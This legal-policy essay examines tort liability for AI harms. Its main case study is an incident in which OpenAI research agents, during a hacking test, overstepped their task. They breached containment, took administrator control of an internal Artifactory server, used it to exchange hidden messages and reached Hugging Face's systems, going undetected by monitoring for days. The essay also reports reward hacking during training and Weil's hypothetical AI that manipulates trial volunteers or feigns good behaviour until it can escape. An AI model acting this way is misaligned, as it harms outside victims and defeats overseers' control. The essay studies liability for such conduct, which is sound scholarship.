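*U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages* (Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey, 2024), a guide from the think tank RAND, examines how American tort law might treat disasters of this type. It begins with the general duty to take reasonable care not to harm other people or their property, which applies to AI developers even if no legislature passes a law about AI. The duty covers storing and testing a model as well as releasing it, so OpenAI could not avoid it by arguing that it never offered the research model for sale.

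OpenAI's own chronology would be Hugging Face's best evidence:

- On 8 May, an agent in a training run tried to reach the internet through Artifactory and failed.
- By 26 May, other agents had succeeded, and an OpenAI team had noticed some of this activity. Agents also used exposed Hugging Face credentials that month.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Staff traced it to ExploitGym agents that were using Artifactory to exchange messages and move through the network, but advised that the run did not need to stop.
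- On 5 July, staff found that agents had taken administrator control of Artifactory, and shut that copy of it down.
- On 7 July, after making repairs, OpenAI restarted its cyber tests. Agents were back on the internet the next day, and nobody at OpenAI detected the new activity until 19 July.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them. That is a little harsh on its response in early July, when it removed the agents' shared credentials, blocked the weak points it knew of and told Artifactory's maker about the flaw. OpenAI could also argue that the agents then used a flaw nobody had known about, and that no group of AI agents was known to have mounted such an attack before. OpenAI says the managers in charge of incident response did not realise the significance of the message board, but this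 helps it less because courts generally treat a company as knowing what its staff learn on the job. It is also responsible for the mistakes of the employees who let the June run continue.

Some of the missing precautions look easy to take. After the breach, OpenAI repeated the test with the software and instructions it gives customers, which tell the model to stay within bounds. In preliminary experiments, the tendency to break into outside systems fell to less than one percent of its earlier level. A second model that checks risky actions before they happen would have flagged most of the dangerous ones. OpenAI had a good reason to turn off the filters that block hacking, since the test was meant to measure hacking. Why the agents needed to work without a reviewer is less clear. OpenAI has since rebuilt much of its research network. Under the federal rules of evidence, plaintiffs can't use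 later repairs to prove carelessness, but they can use them to show that a precaution was feasible if the defendant denies it.

Courts give weight to industry practice, so the intrusions by Anthropic's, Meta's and Google's models might help OpenAI argue that its containment was no worse than normal. But a court can find a whole industry careless. In *T. J. Hooper* (1932), a tugboat company lost two barges in a storm that it would have known about with a radio. The court held the company liable even though few tugs carried radios.

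OpenAI might also have trained the research model carelessly. It found that it had rewarded the model for cheating on some tasks, and that the model probed its surroundings more as training progressed. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI concluded that the breach was as much a failure of alignment as of security. A jury could understand an ignored alarm fairly easily, but would find it much harder to decide how much effort a reasonable developer puts into finding faulty rewards among millions of training attempts.

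On causation, Hugging Face's better argument is that OpenAI should have suspended all such tests until it had secured the network. Stopping the June run alone would not have prevented the attack, because the agents that carried it out started later and used a different flaw. Foreseeability looks easier to prove, since agents had already used stolen access to the same company in May. OpenAI could ask the court to reduce the damages because of the exposed credentials and the flaws in Hugging Face's systems. Under California law, it could not defend itself by arguing that the agents acted autonomously, because a 2025 statute, Assembly Bill 316, removed that defence.

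The largest obstacle is the type of harm. *Software Torts and Software Contracts* (Musser 2025) explains that tort law does not generally require software developers to compensate others for economic injuries caused by bad code. If Hugging Face spent $3 million on investigators and lost some customers, a court might well reject a claim for those losses even if OpenAI was plainly careless. Hugging Face would argue that altered servers and copied code were damage to its property, but courts disagree on when harm to data qualifies.

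Ramakrishnan thinks this gap will leave many victims of AI agents without a remedy. If a developer carelessly releases a sales agent and it defrauds a customer, there may be no one liable in negligence, because the customer lost only money. A human salesman who did the same would be liable for fraud. Ramakrishnan proposes that courts recognise a duty to guard against releasing agents that do things that would be crimes or intentional torts if a person did them. This duty would help Hugging Face only if a court extended it from release to internal testing.

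### Whether a model is a product

Product liability would not help Hugging Face much. It applies to businesses that sell or distribute products, and OpenAI had not supplied the research model to anyone. Ramakrishnan lists internal use, theft of model weights and many free releases among the cases that product liability does not cover. OpenAI did sell GPT-5.6 Sol, whose agents played a smaller part in the attack, but the agents in the test ran a different version from the one customers buy.

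If a customer's copy had carried out the attack, the court would have to decide whether software is a product. The best-known ruling is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the maker of Character.AI, an app that lets people talk to fictional characters, after her 14-year-old son became attached to one of its chatbots and died by suicide. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims go forward. The judge treated the app as a product insofar as the claims concerned defects in the app rather than ideas expressed in its conversations. She also declined to rule at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment.

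*Garcia* is a weak precedent. The judge had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true, and other courts do not have to follow a trial judge's decision. In January 2026, the parties agreed to settle it and four related cases, so no appeals court will review the decision. Ramakrishnan wrote later in 2026 that no state court had clearly decided whether software is a product or a service, and a federal judge applying state tort law can only predict how that state's courts would rule. The ruling is likely to matter more for chatbots than for hacking agents, because an intrusion is much less like speech than a conversation is.

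### Whether the activity is abnormally dangerous

The facts of *Rylands* resemble those of the Hugging Face breach. In both, a business collected something dangerous for its own purposes, and it escaped and damaged a neighbour that had no say. Weil compares frontier AI development to blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger. In the Los Angeles Times, Jack Nelson, a security executive and lawyer, also uses the example of a tiger. He would blame the owner for leaving the cage unlocked, whereas strict liability would make the owner pay even if the cage had a good lock.

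Henson (2024), in *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds*, argues that strict liability suits AI because its creators admit that they do not know what it can do. This is a reasonable argument about the size of the risk, but a plaintiff would also have to show that the activity is uncommon, which depends on how the court describes it. Hundreds of millions of people use AI models, but very few companies give thousands of agents hacking tasks with the safeguards turned off. The small number of companies is less decisive than it looks, because the Third Restatement's commentary treats electric power lines as in common usage even where a single company runs them all, since they reach most buildings. A court could say something similar about the development of AI models. Ramakrishnan adds that dangerous abilities will soon spread to many developers, which would make those abilities harder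 to call uncommon.

To establish strict liability, Hugging Face would also have to prove that the risk remains high even when developers take reasonable care. But to establish negligence, it would argue that OpenAI could have prevented the attack by responding to its own alarms. In 1990, a federal appeals court refused to apply strict liability to a chemical company whose product had leaked from a railway tank car near Chicago, because greater care could have prevented the leak. Plaintiffs can make both arguments in the alternative, but the more avoidable the breach looks, the weaker the case for strict liability.

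The Third Restatement also requires a risk of physical harm, meaning injury or property damage. An agent that could shut down a hospital or a power station would qualify more easily than one that copied code. Under current law, a court would probably not call the July test abnormally dangerous, though a legislature could change the law.

### The agent's intent and the company's

If an OpenAI employee had broken into Hugging Face to finish an assignment, OpenAI might have been liable as the employer, because an employee who breaks the rules while trying to do the job can still be acting in the course of employment. But a model is not an employee. Dickinson Wright explains that the Restatement of Agency treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California let a job applicant argue that the vendor of an AI hiring tool was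 the employer's agent, but the alleged agent was the company, not its software.

An employer pays only if the employee committed a tort, so a court that extended employer's liability to models would also need a standard for a model's conduct, such as what a careful person or a careful model would have done. Ramakrishnan thinks extending liability this way has serious conceptual problems and prefers to ask whether the developer was careless.

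The law firm says that treating agents as tools counts against companies, because a company cannot blame its tool. This is right for negligence but not for hacking. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, prohibits intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation, and victims who lose at least $5,000 can sue under it. Prosecutors can often attribute an employee's intent to the employer, but a tool has no intent in law. If the agents are tools, OpenAI broke the Act only if somebody there meant to get into Hugging Face's systems.

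Nothing published so far suggests that anyone at OpenAI intended the intrusions. METR found that some agents joined the attack even though they recognised in their written reasoning that it was outside their task. A Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's own investigation told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". These accounts differ about the agents, but neither is evidence of what OpenAI's staff intended. Kiran Raj, a former Justice Department official, told the Los Angeles Times that it would be "a pretty big stretch" to claim that the companies had intended the intrusions.

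Michael Zweiback, a former federal prosecutor, thinks the department has laws it could use against a company that tests its agents recklessly. The federal act punishes reckless damage to a computer, but only if the damage follows an intentional intrusion. Prosecutors would have a better case if a company's staff learned that agents were inside someone else's network and left them running. The FBI's director, Kash Patel, has suggested that the bureau will concentrate on people who create models to commit crimes.

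By November 2026, two lawsuits over the conduct of OpenAI's agents were under way, according to Dickinson Wright, but neither was brought by Hugging Face to recover its losses. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, a nonprofit, has sued under California's computer-crime statute and its unfair competition law. The computer-crime statute also requires a knowing act, and it gives the right to sue to the owner or lessee of the affected computer or data, so the nonprofit may have trouble showing that it is entitled to sue. In its defence, OpenAI points to the technical report it published and to a model it withheld for safety reasons.

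Florida's attorney general has sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, mainly alleging that the company misled consumers about safety. The state wants a court order that would, among other things, stop OpenAI from developing new models without safeguards approved by a third party. A consumer-protection claim does not require intent to hack. But such an order would work more like regulation than damages, and it would not establish who pays for a breach.

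### When a user directs the harm

Suppose a customer tells an agent to break into a competitor's network, and it does. Intent is no longer a problem, because the customer has plainly broken the hacking laws and owes the victim damages. But the customer may be anonymous, abroad or penniless, so the victim will seek compensation from the developer.

Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey report that most American courts will hold a defendant liable for carelessly enabling someone else to do harm if the misuse was reasonably foreseeable. Some courts require the misuse to have been especially foreseeable, and some reject such claims even then, as has happened in cases about guns. Developers would find it hard to argue that misuse of their models was unforeseeable, because they publicly discuss it and spend money on preventing it, but many of the feared misuses have never happened. The three expect states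 to reach different answers.

A developer that runs its model on its own servers has far more control over how customers use it than a gun shop has over a gun after the sale. To prevent misuse, the developer can verify who its customers are, watch for suspicious requests and cut people off. A victim could therefore argue that the developer was careless every day it failed to notice a customer's hacking, and not only when it released the model.

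None of this means the developer should pay for every crime in which its model played a part. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns enough to rob a cryptocurrency wallet. He doubts that any court would make the developer pay simply because the lessons were good. Similarly, courts have ruled that car dealers need not check whether customers have driving licences. They have also generally refused to treat selling a dangerous item as an abnormally dangerous activity, reasoning that the danger lies in how the buyer uses it.

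Some cases fall between a user's crime and a model's malfunction. *First County Bank v. OpenAI*, filed in December 2025, concerns a man who killed his mother, allegedly after ChatGPT had supported his delusion that she was plotting against him. He did not set out to misuse the chatbot, and the complaint blames its answers for his decision to kill her. Ramakrishnan's proposed inference from a plain malfunction would cover chatbot behaviour like this.

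When a user and a developer are both at fault, a jury may divide the responsibility between them. If it assigns 80 percent to the user and 20 percent to the developer for a $10 million loss, some states would make the developer pay $2 million. Others would let the victim collect the full $10 million from the developer, which would then have to seek the user's share from the user. A developer whose users include many insolvent criminals would have much more reason to prevent misuse in the second group of states.

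### Open-weight models that others have altered

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them, train the model further and remove its safeguards. The developer can't watch what happens to the copies or take them back. An altered copy might break into a bank's computer systems years later, after several people have passed it on.

Under negligence, the victim would have to argue that publishing the weights was careless. Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey recommend releasing dangerous systems in ways that make it less likely that others will remove the safeguards. If a developer knew that anyone could remove them cheaply and that the model could then run cyberattacks by itself, a jury might well find the release unreasonable. The developer would answer that open weights have benefits, such as letting outside researchers study the model, and that the criminal could have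 used a different open model. The second argument is about causation, and it gets stronger as more developers publish similar models.

Product liability fits even less well here than in the Hugging Face case. Many developers give their weights away, so there may be no commercial sale. The plaintiff also has to show that the defect existed before anyone altered the model. Courts have also protected companies that supply sound components to manufacturers of defective products. In *O'Neil v. Crane* (2012), California's highest court did so partly because a supplier could hardly insure against every product that might contain its part. The developer of a general-purpose model has the same difficulty, because thousands of businesses adapt the model for their own purposes.

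People can also cause harm by altering a model carelessly, without criminal intent. In Ramakrishnan's example, a university takes a developer's weights and carelessly trains the model to diagnose rare diseases, and a patient is misdiagnosed. He would hold the university liable, but not the developer unless it had some reason to expect carelessness. The AI researcher Andrew Ng goes further, arguing that only specific applications should create liability, never the underlying model. Ramakrishnan rejects as indefensible the view that developers should not be liable for foreseeable misuse. Ng's rule would indeed remove any legal reason for developers to make open models hard to misuse, and the people who adapt a model can rarely fix a dangerous ability as well as its developer can.

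### European law

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, classifies software as a product, including AI systems and software supplied over the internet. American courts have not settled whether software is a product. The new directive applies to products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026. Older products remain under the 1985 directive, which did not mention software.

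Under the directive, a claimant still has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not carelessness. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. It can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. Manufacturers remain responsible for defects that arise from updates, or from what a system learns, while the system is under their control. Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and puts it back on the market counts as its manufacturer. The directive does not apply to free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so a model that a hobbyist releases on those terms would be exempt.

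Hugging Face could not recover anything under these rules. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used exclusively for work, and the loss of data not used professionally. The rules don't cover a company's server repair costs. The research model had also never come onto the European market.

A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have dealt with claims based on fault. The European Commission introduced it in 2022 to help victims obtain evidence about high-risk systems and to let courts presume in some cases that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. A business in Hugging Face's position would have to rely on the national law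 of a member state, and member states differ in how they treat purely financial loss.

### Contracts that move the loss to customers

Developers can reduce their liability through their contracts with customers. Dickinson Wright describes the updated commercial terms of one of the largest providers, which make business customers "solely responsible" if the AI makes a mistake. A company that lets the provider's agent handle its payments might have no claim against the provider if the agent sent money to the wrong account.

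The developer's customer may still be liable to its own customers. When Air Canada's website chatbot gave a traveller wrong information about fares, the airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own answers. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal rejected this argument and made the airline pay. In most American states, a deal made by a company's software agent can also bind the company, even if no employee looked at it.

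A contract does not bind people who never agreed to it. Lawfare points out that a developer owes a duty of care, independent of any contract, to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk. OpenAI's terms with its customers would therefore be no defence to a claim by another company its agents had hacked. The European directive goes further by barring manufacturers from using contract terms to limit their liability to an injured person.

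Even so, a contract can change who ultimately bears the loss. Suppose an agent does $1 million of damage to a stranger, and a court orders the developer to pay $600,000 and the customer $400,000. If the customer has agreed to indemnify the developer, meaning to repay whatever the developer has to pay others, the customer bears the full $1 million. The developer then has little financial reason to make the agent safer, unless it expects the customer to run out of money. A customer that understood the risk would demand a lower price for accepting it, which would return some of the cost to the developer. But few customers can judge how an agent will behave. They can restrict what it has access to, but they usually cannot retrain it.

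## Harms larger than the developer can pay

A company can lose no more than its assets, so once the damages from a disaster exceed them, a worse disaster costs it nothing extra. Lawyers call a defendant judgment-proof if it cannot pay the damages a court would award. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of a person with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm. He has no more reason to be careful than if he could cause only $30,000. Similarly, an electric utility with assets of $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, because it can lose only the $100 million.

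### How limited assets weaken the incentive

If a developer has assets of W and an accident would do H dollars of harm, the developer no longer minimises x + p(x)H. It minimises

x + p(x) · min(W, H)

where min(W, H) is the smaller of the two amounts. The $2.5 billion safety measure in the earlier example saved a developer that could pay in full $4 billion in expected damages, by cutting the chance of a $4 trillion catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. If the developer has only $1 trillion, the measure saves it 0.1 percent of $1 trillion, or $1 billion, so it does not spend the $2.5 billion. It would need to be able to pay $2.5 trillion before strict liability made the measure worth buying.

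Negligence deters somewhat better than strict liability here, as Shavell points out, because a developer that takes due care avoids liability altogether. The table assumes that the court can judge the safety measure, and it leaves out whether the measure would have prevented the particular accident.

| What the developer could pay | Saving under strict liability | Saving under negligence | Who adopts the $2.5 billion measure? |
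| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $0.2 trillion | $0.2 billion | $0.4 billion | Nobody |
| $1 trillion | $1 billion | $2 billion | Nobody |
| $2 trillion | $2 billion | $4 billion | Only a developer under negligence |
| $3 trillion | $3 billion | $6 billion | A developer under either rule |

*On the Judgment Proof Problem*, a reply to Shavell, reaches the opposite ranking when precautions cost money and not just effort. A company can't lose money in a lawsuit that it has already spent on safety, so precautions are slightly cheaper for a strictly liable company that expects that an accident would bankrupt it. This effect is tiny in the AI example, where having $2.5 billion less to lose, at a 0.1 percent risk, is worth $2.5 million.

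Limited assets also distort the developer's decision about whether to release the system. Suppose again that the developer would earn $5 billion from it and nobody else would benefit. Under strict liability with full payment, the developer kept the system off the market. With only $1 trillion to lose, it releases the system without the safety measure and expects to pay $2 billion in damages. The developer makes $3 billion on average, but society as a whole loses $3 billion on average.

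If a catastrophe kills everyone, no court or plaintiff survives and the developer pays nothing. A precaution that prevents only this outcome therefore does not reduce the developer's expected damages, even if its assets are unlimited. Investors also have no reason to mark down the shares of a developer that takes this risk. The blogger thezvi remarks in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic's shares and bonds would perform equally well if AI killed everyone. Executives would also die, which gives them a personal reason to be careful, but that reason exists without any liability law. It also has little effect on an executive who thinks the risk is negligible or that a rival would build the system anyway.

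### What a leading developer could pay

Anthropic has published more about its finances than most AI developers because it sold shares to the public in November 2026. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, the offer price of $83 a share valued the company at around $1.5 trillion, and the opening price of $111.50 valued it at around $2 trillion. Even the higher valuation is less than the $2.5 trillion that makes the measure worth buying under strict liability.

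Victims could not collect the company's market value anyway. Market value is the share price multiplied by the number of shares, and the share price depends on the profits that investors expect. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that the shares ended their first day at just over $97. That fall from the opening price took roughly $260 billion off the company's value in a few hours, without any disaster. After a catastrophe, customers would leave, governments might order the company to switch its models off, and plaintiffs would have a claim on any future profits. Anthropic could try to raise money by selling more shares, but hardly anyone would buy part of a company that owed $4 trillion.

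Under limited liability, shareholders can lose what they paid for their shares, but they do not have to pay the rest of the damages. An investor who sold her shares the day before the disaster keeps any profit she made.

The money Anthropic holds is a better guide to what it could pay. According to thezvi, the prospectus lists $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments at the end of June 2026. The share sale raised about $79.4 billion more. Ignoring earnings and spending since June, the total is about $211 billion, or 5 percent of a $4 trillion harm. If the developer could pay only that much, the safety measure would save it about $0.2 billion in expected damages, less than a tenth of what the measure costs.

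Other creditors would want a share. The Wall Street Journal, which thezvi quotes, counted about $450 billion of cloud computing agreements over the next seven to ten years, most of which Anthropic cannot cancel. If the cloud companies claimed the full amount in a bankruptcy and ranked equally with the victims, the victims would get about $190 billion of the $211 billion. In practice, the cloud companies would claim less, because they could rent the computers to someone else. But because Anthropic rents so much of its computing power, it owns fewer machines that a court could sell. Its most valuable property is probably its models, and a court might hesitate to sell a model that had caused a catastrophe.

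Liability works much better for smaller harms. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case brought by authors, and it had $16.8 billion in revenue in the third quarter of 2026 alone. A company that survives can also pay damages out of later profits. Liability for a $10 billion cyberattack should therefore still give a developer of this size the full incentive to prevent it, if victims can win in court.

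In the prospectus it filed in October 2026, Anthropic warns that its models may take harmful actions on their own and that its "contractual protections and insurance may be insufficient", according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports the company's statement that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", may be able to cover a catastrophic incident. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* quotes the company's warning of "potentially significant uninsured losses" as a result.

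In these passages, Anthropic tells investors that it could not expect to pay for a catastrophe. Companies list every risk they can think of in a prospectus, partly because investors can sue over omissions, so readers can't infer from the passages how likely Anthropic thinks a catastrophe is.

OpenAI's financial position is harder to judge because the available figures are from October 2025. At that time, it had about $300 million of insurance for emerging AI risks and was considering setting aside some of its roughly $60 billion in investor funds for lawsuits, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*, which cites the Financial Times.

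### The bankruptcy of Character.AI

Smaller developers can be judgment-proof against even ordinary claims. Character Technologies, the company behind the chatbot app in the *Garcia* case, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. Investors had valued it at $1 billion in 2023, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai’s assets*. Three years later, Mint reports, it estimated both its assets and its liabilities at between $50 million and $100 million.

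The company filed under Chapter 11, which lets a business keep operating under court supervision while it reorganises or sells itself. Disney agreed to pay $20 million for a permanent, non-exclusive licence to the company's intellectual property, as a "stalking-horse" bid (an opening offer that others could beat). According to the company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), the court approved the bidding rules on 4 November. The company expected to complete a sale by late November or early December and said it would close the app if nobody offered to keep it running.

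Lawsuits alone don't explain Character.AI's bankruptcy. Families had sued over the deaths and injuries of their children, Kentucky and Pennsylvania had also sued, and the chief executive, Colin Adams, blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", as CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* reports. But Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports that in court the company blamed high development costs. It was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, mostly on computing power and staff. At about $100 million a year, those losses were at least as much as everything it owned, so it would soon have needed new money even if nobody had sued.

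The lawsuits probably made that money harder to find. An investor or buyer would have had to worry about the state cases, and the company had restricted the app for minors, which may have reduced its number of users. No published figure separates these effects from the company's ordinary losses. The business looks unprofitable enough to have failed without the lawsuits, though they seem to have made it fail sooner.

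In an American bankruptcy, lenders with a claim on particular assets are usually paid first, followed by the costs of the case. Injured people generally share what is left with suppliers and other ordinary creditors. If Disney's $20 million were all the company raised, and it owed between $50 million and $100 million, creditors as a group would get 20 to 40 cents on the dollar before legal costs. Selling other assets would raise that figure, while large awards in pending cases would lower it. The company hopes to use the bankruptcy to settle all the private lawsuits and government investigations together.

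The families who settled earlier in 2026 may recover more, because Google also agreed to those settlements and is not bankrupt. Google had licensed the start-up's technology and rehired its founders in 2024. Disney later hired the start-up's previous chief executive and several of its engineers. Creditors can sell a company's software, but they cannot stop its most valuable employees from leaving, so an AI start-up can lose much of its worth well before victims get a judgment.

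### Evidence from oil wells, factories and small firms

Researchers have tested whether companies take less care when they can escape their debts through bankruptcy. In a 2019 paper, *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, the economist Judson Boomhower studied oil and gas producers in Texas. Operators are supposed to plug a well with cement when it runs dry, but a small operator could go bankrupt and leave the state with the bill. In 2001, Texas began requiring every operator to post a bond, a financial guarantee that the state can use if the operator doesn't clean up. The standard amounts ranged from $25,000 for operators with up to ten wells to $250,000 for those with a hundred or more.

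Each operator had to comply when its annual licence came up for renewal, so similar companies became subject to the rule in different months. This let Boomhower compare companies that already needed a bond with those that did not yet need one. Roughly 6 percent of producers left the industry almost immediately, and they tended to be small companies with poor environmental records. Larger companies with better records took over most of their production. Among small firms, production fell and environmental outcomes improved substantially.

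This is good evidence that limited assets had been encouraging careless companies to stay in business. It is less clear how much a similar rule would help with AI. Well leaks are more common and less expensive than an AI catastrophe would be, and a company selling bonds can check an operator's record before setting a price. A $250,000 bond could cover much of the cost of a few abandoned wells, but even a $50 billion bond would cover only about 1 percent of a $4 trillion harm.

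In *The Limits of Limited Liability* (2021), Pat Akey and Ian Appel studied the protection that a corporate group gets from putting a factory in a subsidiary, a company owned by another company (its parent). They used the Supreme Court's 1998 decision in *United States v. Bestfoods*. The court ruled that a parent must pay to clean up a subsidiary's pollution only if the parent ran the polluting facility itself or misused the corporate form. Owning and controlling the subsidiary is not enough. Courts in some parts of the country had previously made parents pay more readily, so the decision gave parents there new protection but changed little elsewhere.

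Akey and Appel compared factories in the two sets of regions before and after the decision. Subsidiaries whose parents gained protection increased their toxic emissions by 5 to 9 percent relative to the others. They invested less in equipment to reduce pollution, and did not seem to be producing more. This is close to the evidence required for the third premise, since it links a change in who pays to a change in spending on precautions. The effect is fairly modest, though, and the factories already knew which equipment would work, while an AI developer often does not know which precautions will.

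Companies can also move dangerous work out of the corporate group entirely. Cancers from workplace chemicals may appear decades after exposure, by which time a small employer may have closed. In *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards* (1990), Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins compared American industries by how much contact workers had with carcinogens, and found that the number of small firms had grown faster in the more hazardous ones. They estimated that efforts to avoid liability had increased the number of small corporations in the United States by about 20 percent between 1967 and 1980.

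Their evidence is weaker than that of the other two studies, because hazardous industries differ from safe ones in many ways and small firms had other reasons to grow, such as lighter regulation. But the incentive they describe applies to AI. A shell company couldn't afford to train a leading model alone, but it could afford to run one. A developer could license its model to a small firm that owns almost nothing, rents its computers by the month and operates the riskiest agents.

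### Making parents, investors and executives pay

If the developer cannot pay, the law could extend liability to another party that can. Shavell argues that this reduces risk to the extent that the other party has assets of its own and can control what the injurer does.

A parent company often meets both conditions. If a large technology company owned an AI laboratory as a subsidiary, making the parent liable would put the whole group's assets at stake. American courts allow this, which lawyers call piercing the corporate veil, only in unusual cases. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a pedestrian injured by a taxi in New York sued the man behind the taxi business, who had divided his fleet among ten corporations, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance. New York's highest court held that this was not enough to make him pay personally. A legislature could adopt a stricter rule for AI,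 and the pollution study suggests that parents would respond. The rule would not affect a developer that has no parent, such as Anthropic.

Investors together have far more money than any developer. In *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* (1991), Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman proposed that shareholders pay any damages a corporation cannot, in proportion to their holdings. Anthropic had about 18 billion shares at its offer price, counting employees' options. If it could pay $1 trillion of a $4 trillion harm, shareholders would owe the other $3 trillion, or about $166 a share, twice what a buyer in the offering paid.

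Before the catastrophe, this would seem a small burden, since a 0.2 percent chance of owing $166 a share is worth about 33 cents. Yet it would restore the missing incentive. The safety measure would now save shareholders $3 billion and the company $1 billion, which together is more than its $2.5 billion cost, so well-informed shareholders would want the company to buy it.

Shareholders might not be able to insist on it, because a single special share gives Anthropic's founders 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters, and Google and Amazon hold shares that normally carry no vote. Public shareholders could still put pressure on the founders by selling, since founders care about the share price. But a liability rule that covered only controlling owners would reach the founders and miss Google and Amazon, which have much more money. Covering all shareholders would require courts to collect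 from millions of people and funds, many of them abroad. Rich investors could also avoid liability by selling their shares to buyers with no assets to seize.

Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, discusses a related problem with making lenders liable. If a bank may have to pay for a borrower's accidents but cannot observe how careful the borrower is, it will charge more for the loan. The higher charge leaves the borrower with fewer assets at stake, so it may take even less care. Making the lender pay for only part of the harm can therefore work better than making it pay for all of it. Investors in AI face the same problem, since even a developer's own staff struggle to tell whether a model is aligned.

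Executives know more than investors, but holding them personally liable would add little to what victims can collect. If an executive with $1 billion stood to lose all of it, the safety measure would save her only $1 million in expected losses. Much of her fortune is probably in the company's shares, which a catastrophe would make worthless anyway. Personal liability could still change her decision, because her own wealth would be at risk, whereas most of the $2.5 billion would come from other people. It could also make her refuse worthwhile projects. It would have an effect only if the law stopped the company from reimbursing or insuring her.

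The threat of prison does not depend on wealth, and Shavell includes criminal penalties among the possible remedies while noting that they are costly to impose. Guilt would also be difficult to prove, because a prosecutor would normally have to show that a particular executive knew about a serious risk or recklessly ignored it. Criminal penalties would therefore suit the case of an executive who buried a warning from her own safety staff, but would do little about one who sincerely underestimated the danger.

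### Requiring developers to have more money

Texas used a bond to keep out operators that could not pay for their wells, and a law could similarly bar companies below a certain size from developing or running dangerous models. Shavell shows that such a minimum can help, because the companies with the least to lose take the least care and are the most likely to start projects that are not worth the risk. But it can also exclude too many companies. In an example from his earlier article, a chemical plant might cause millions of dollars of damage, but accidents are so rare that the expected harm is only about $100,000. Requiring $2 million in assets would shut out companies that could easily afford that. In his model, the best minimum is therefore always lower than the possible harm.

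For AI, a minimum of $2.5 trillion would exclude every developer. A much lower minimum would exclude companies like Character Technologies, whose victims cannot count on full payment even now, but also university laboratories and new competitors. It would not change the incentives of a large developer that already had the money.

The developer would also have to keep the money available. Otherwise it could meet the requirement on the day it got its licence and spend everything on computing the next year. Suppose a developer borrowed $50 billion and locked it in a fund for victims. thezvi puts the yield on Anthropic's junior debt at around 8.5 percent. If the developer borrowed at that rate and the fund earned 4 percent, the difference would cost it $2.25 billion a year, almost as much as the safety measure. The fund would raise the measure's value to the developer by at most $50 million.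 It would help compensate the victims of smaller accidents, but it would be a very expensive way to make the developer more careful about a rare catastrophe.

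## Punitive damages for near misses

A developer that could never pay for a catastrophe can often pay for a smaller accident that happens first. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) proposes charging the developer for the catastrophe it risked when such an accident is a near miss, meaning a harm small enough to compensate that reveals a risk of a far larger one. The developer would pay compensatory damages equal to the victims' losses, plus punitive damages for the part of the larger risk for which no court could ever collect damages.

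Weil describes an AI system running a clinical trial of a risky drug. It cannot recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it manipulates people into taking part instead of reporting the problem, and some of them fall ill and sue. Neither the developer nor the drug company wanted it to do this. A system that understood its situation better might have behaved well until it had a chance to escape human control. Weil doubts that the developer could have known before release which kind of system it had.

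In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages to Mitigate Catastrophic AI Risk* (2024), Weil supposes that this system created a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction. The developer would then owe a millionth of the value of everyone's lives, divided among the injured patients. At $10 million a life, roughly the figure American regulators use, the total would be $80 billion.

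### Damages that nobody collects

The usual economic argument for punitive damages is that wrongdoers often escape liability. If only one victim in five sues, a court has to award her five times her loss to make the developer bear the whole harm, and four fifths of that award is punitive. In general, if a harm of H dollars leads to payment with probability q, the right award is

H / q

*Deterrence and Damages* calls this the multiplier principle and notes that some judges have begun to recognise it as a possible reason for punitive damages. In *Punitive Damages*, Polinsky and Shavell (1998) argue that courts seeking deterrence should ordinarily award them only when the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability. American courts put more weight on the defendant's wealth and how reprehensible its conduct was. Polinsky and Shavell also doubt that punitive damages really punish companies,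 because shareholders and customers often bear the cost while the guilty employees do not. This objection matters less for Weil, who wants to change the company's decisions.

Multiplying the damages for a catastrophe would not affect a developer that cannot pay them even once. Weil therefore proposes punitive damages for near misses, which happen more often and leave the developer solvent. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* (2024), he concedes that there is no precedent for calculating punitive damages from risks that never materialised. The closest comparison he offered Filan comes from criminal law, where attempted murder carries a longer sentence than a beating with no intent to kill.

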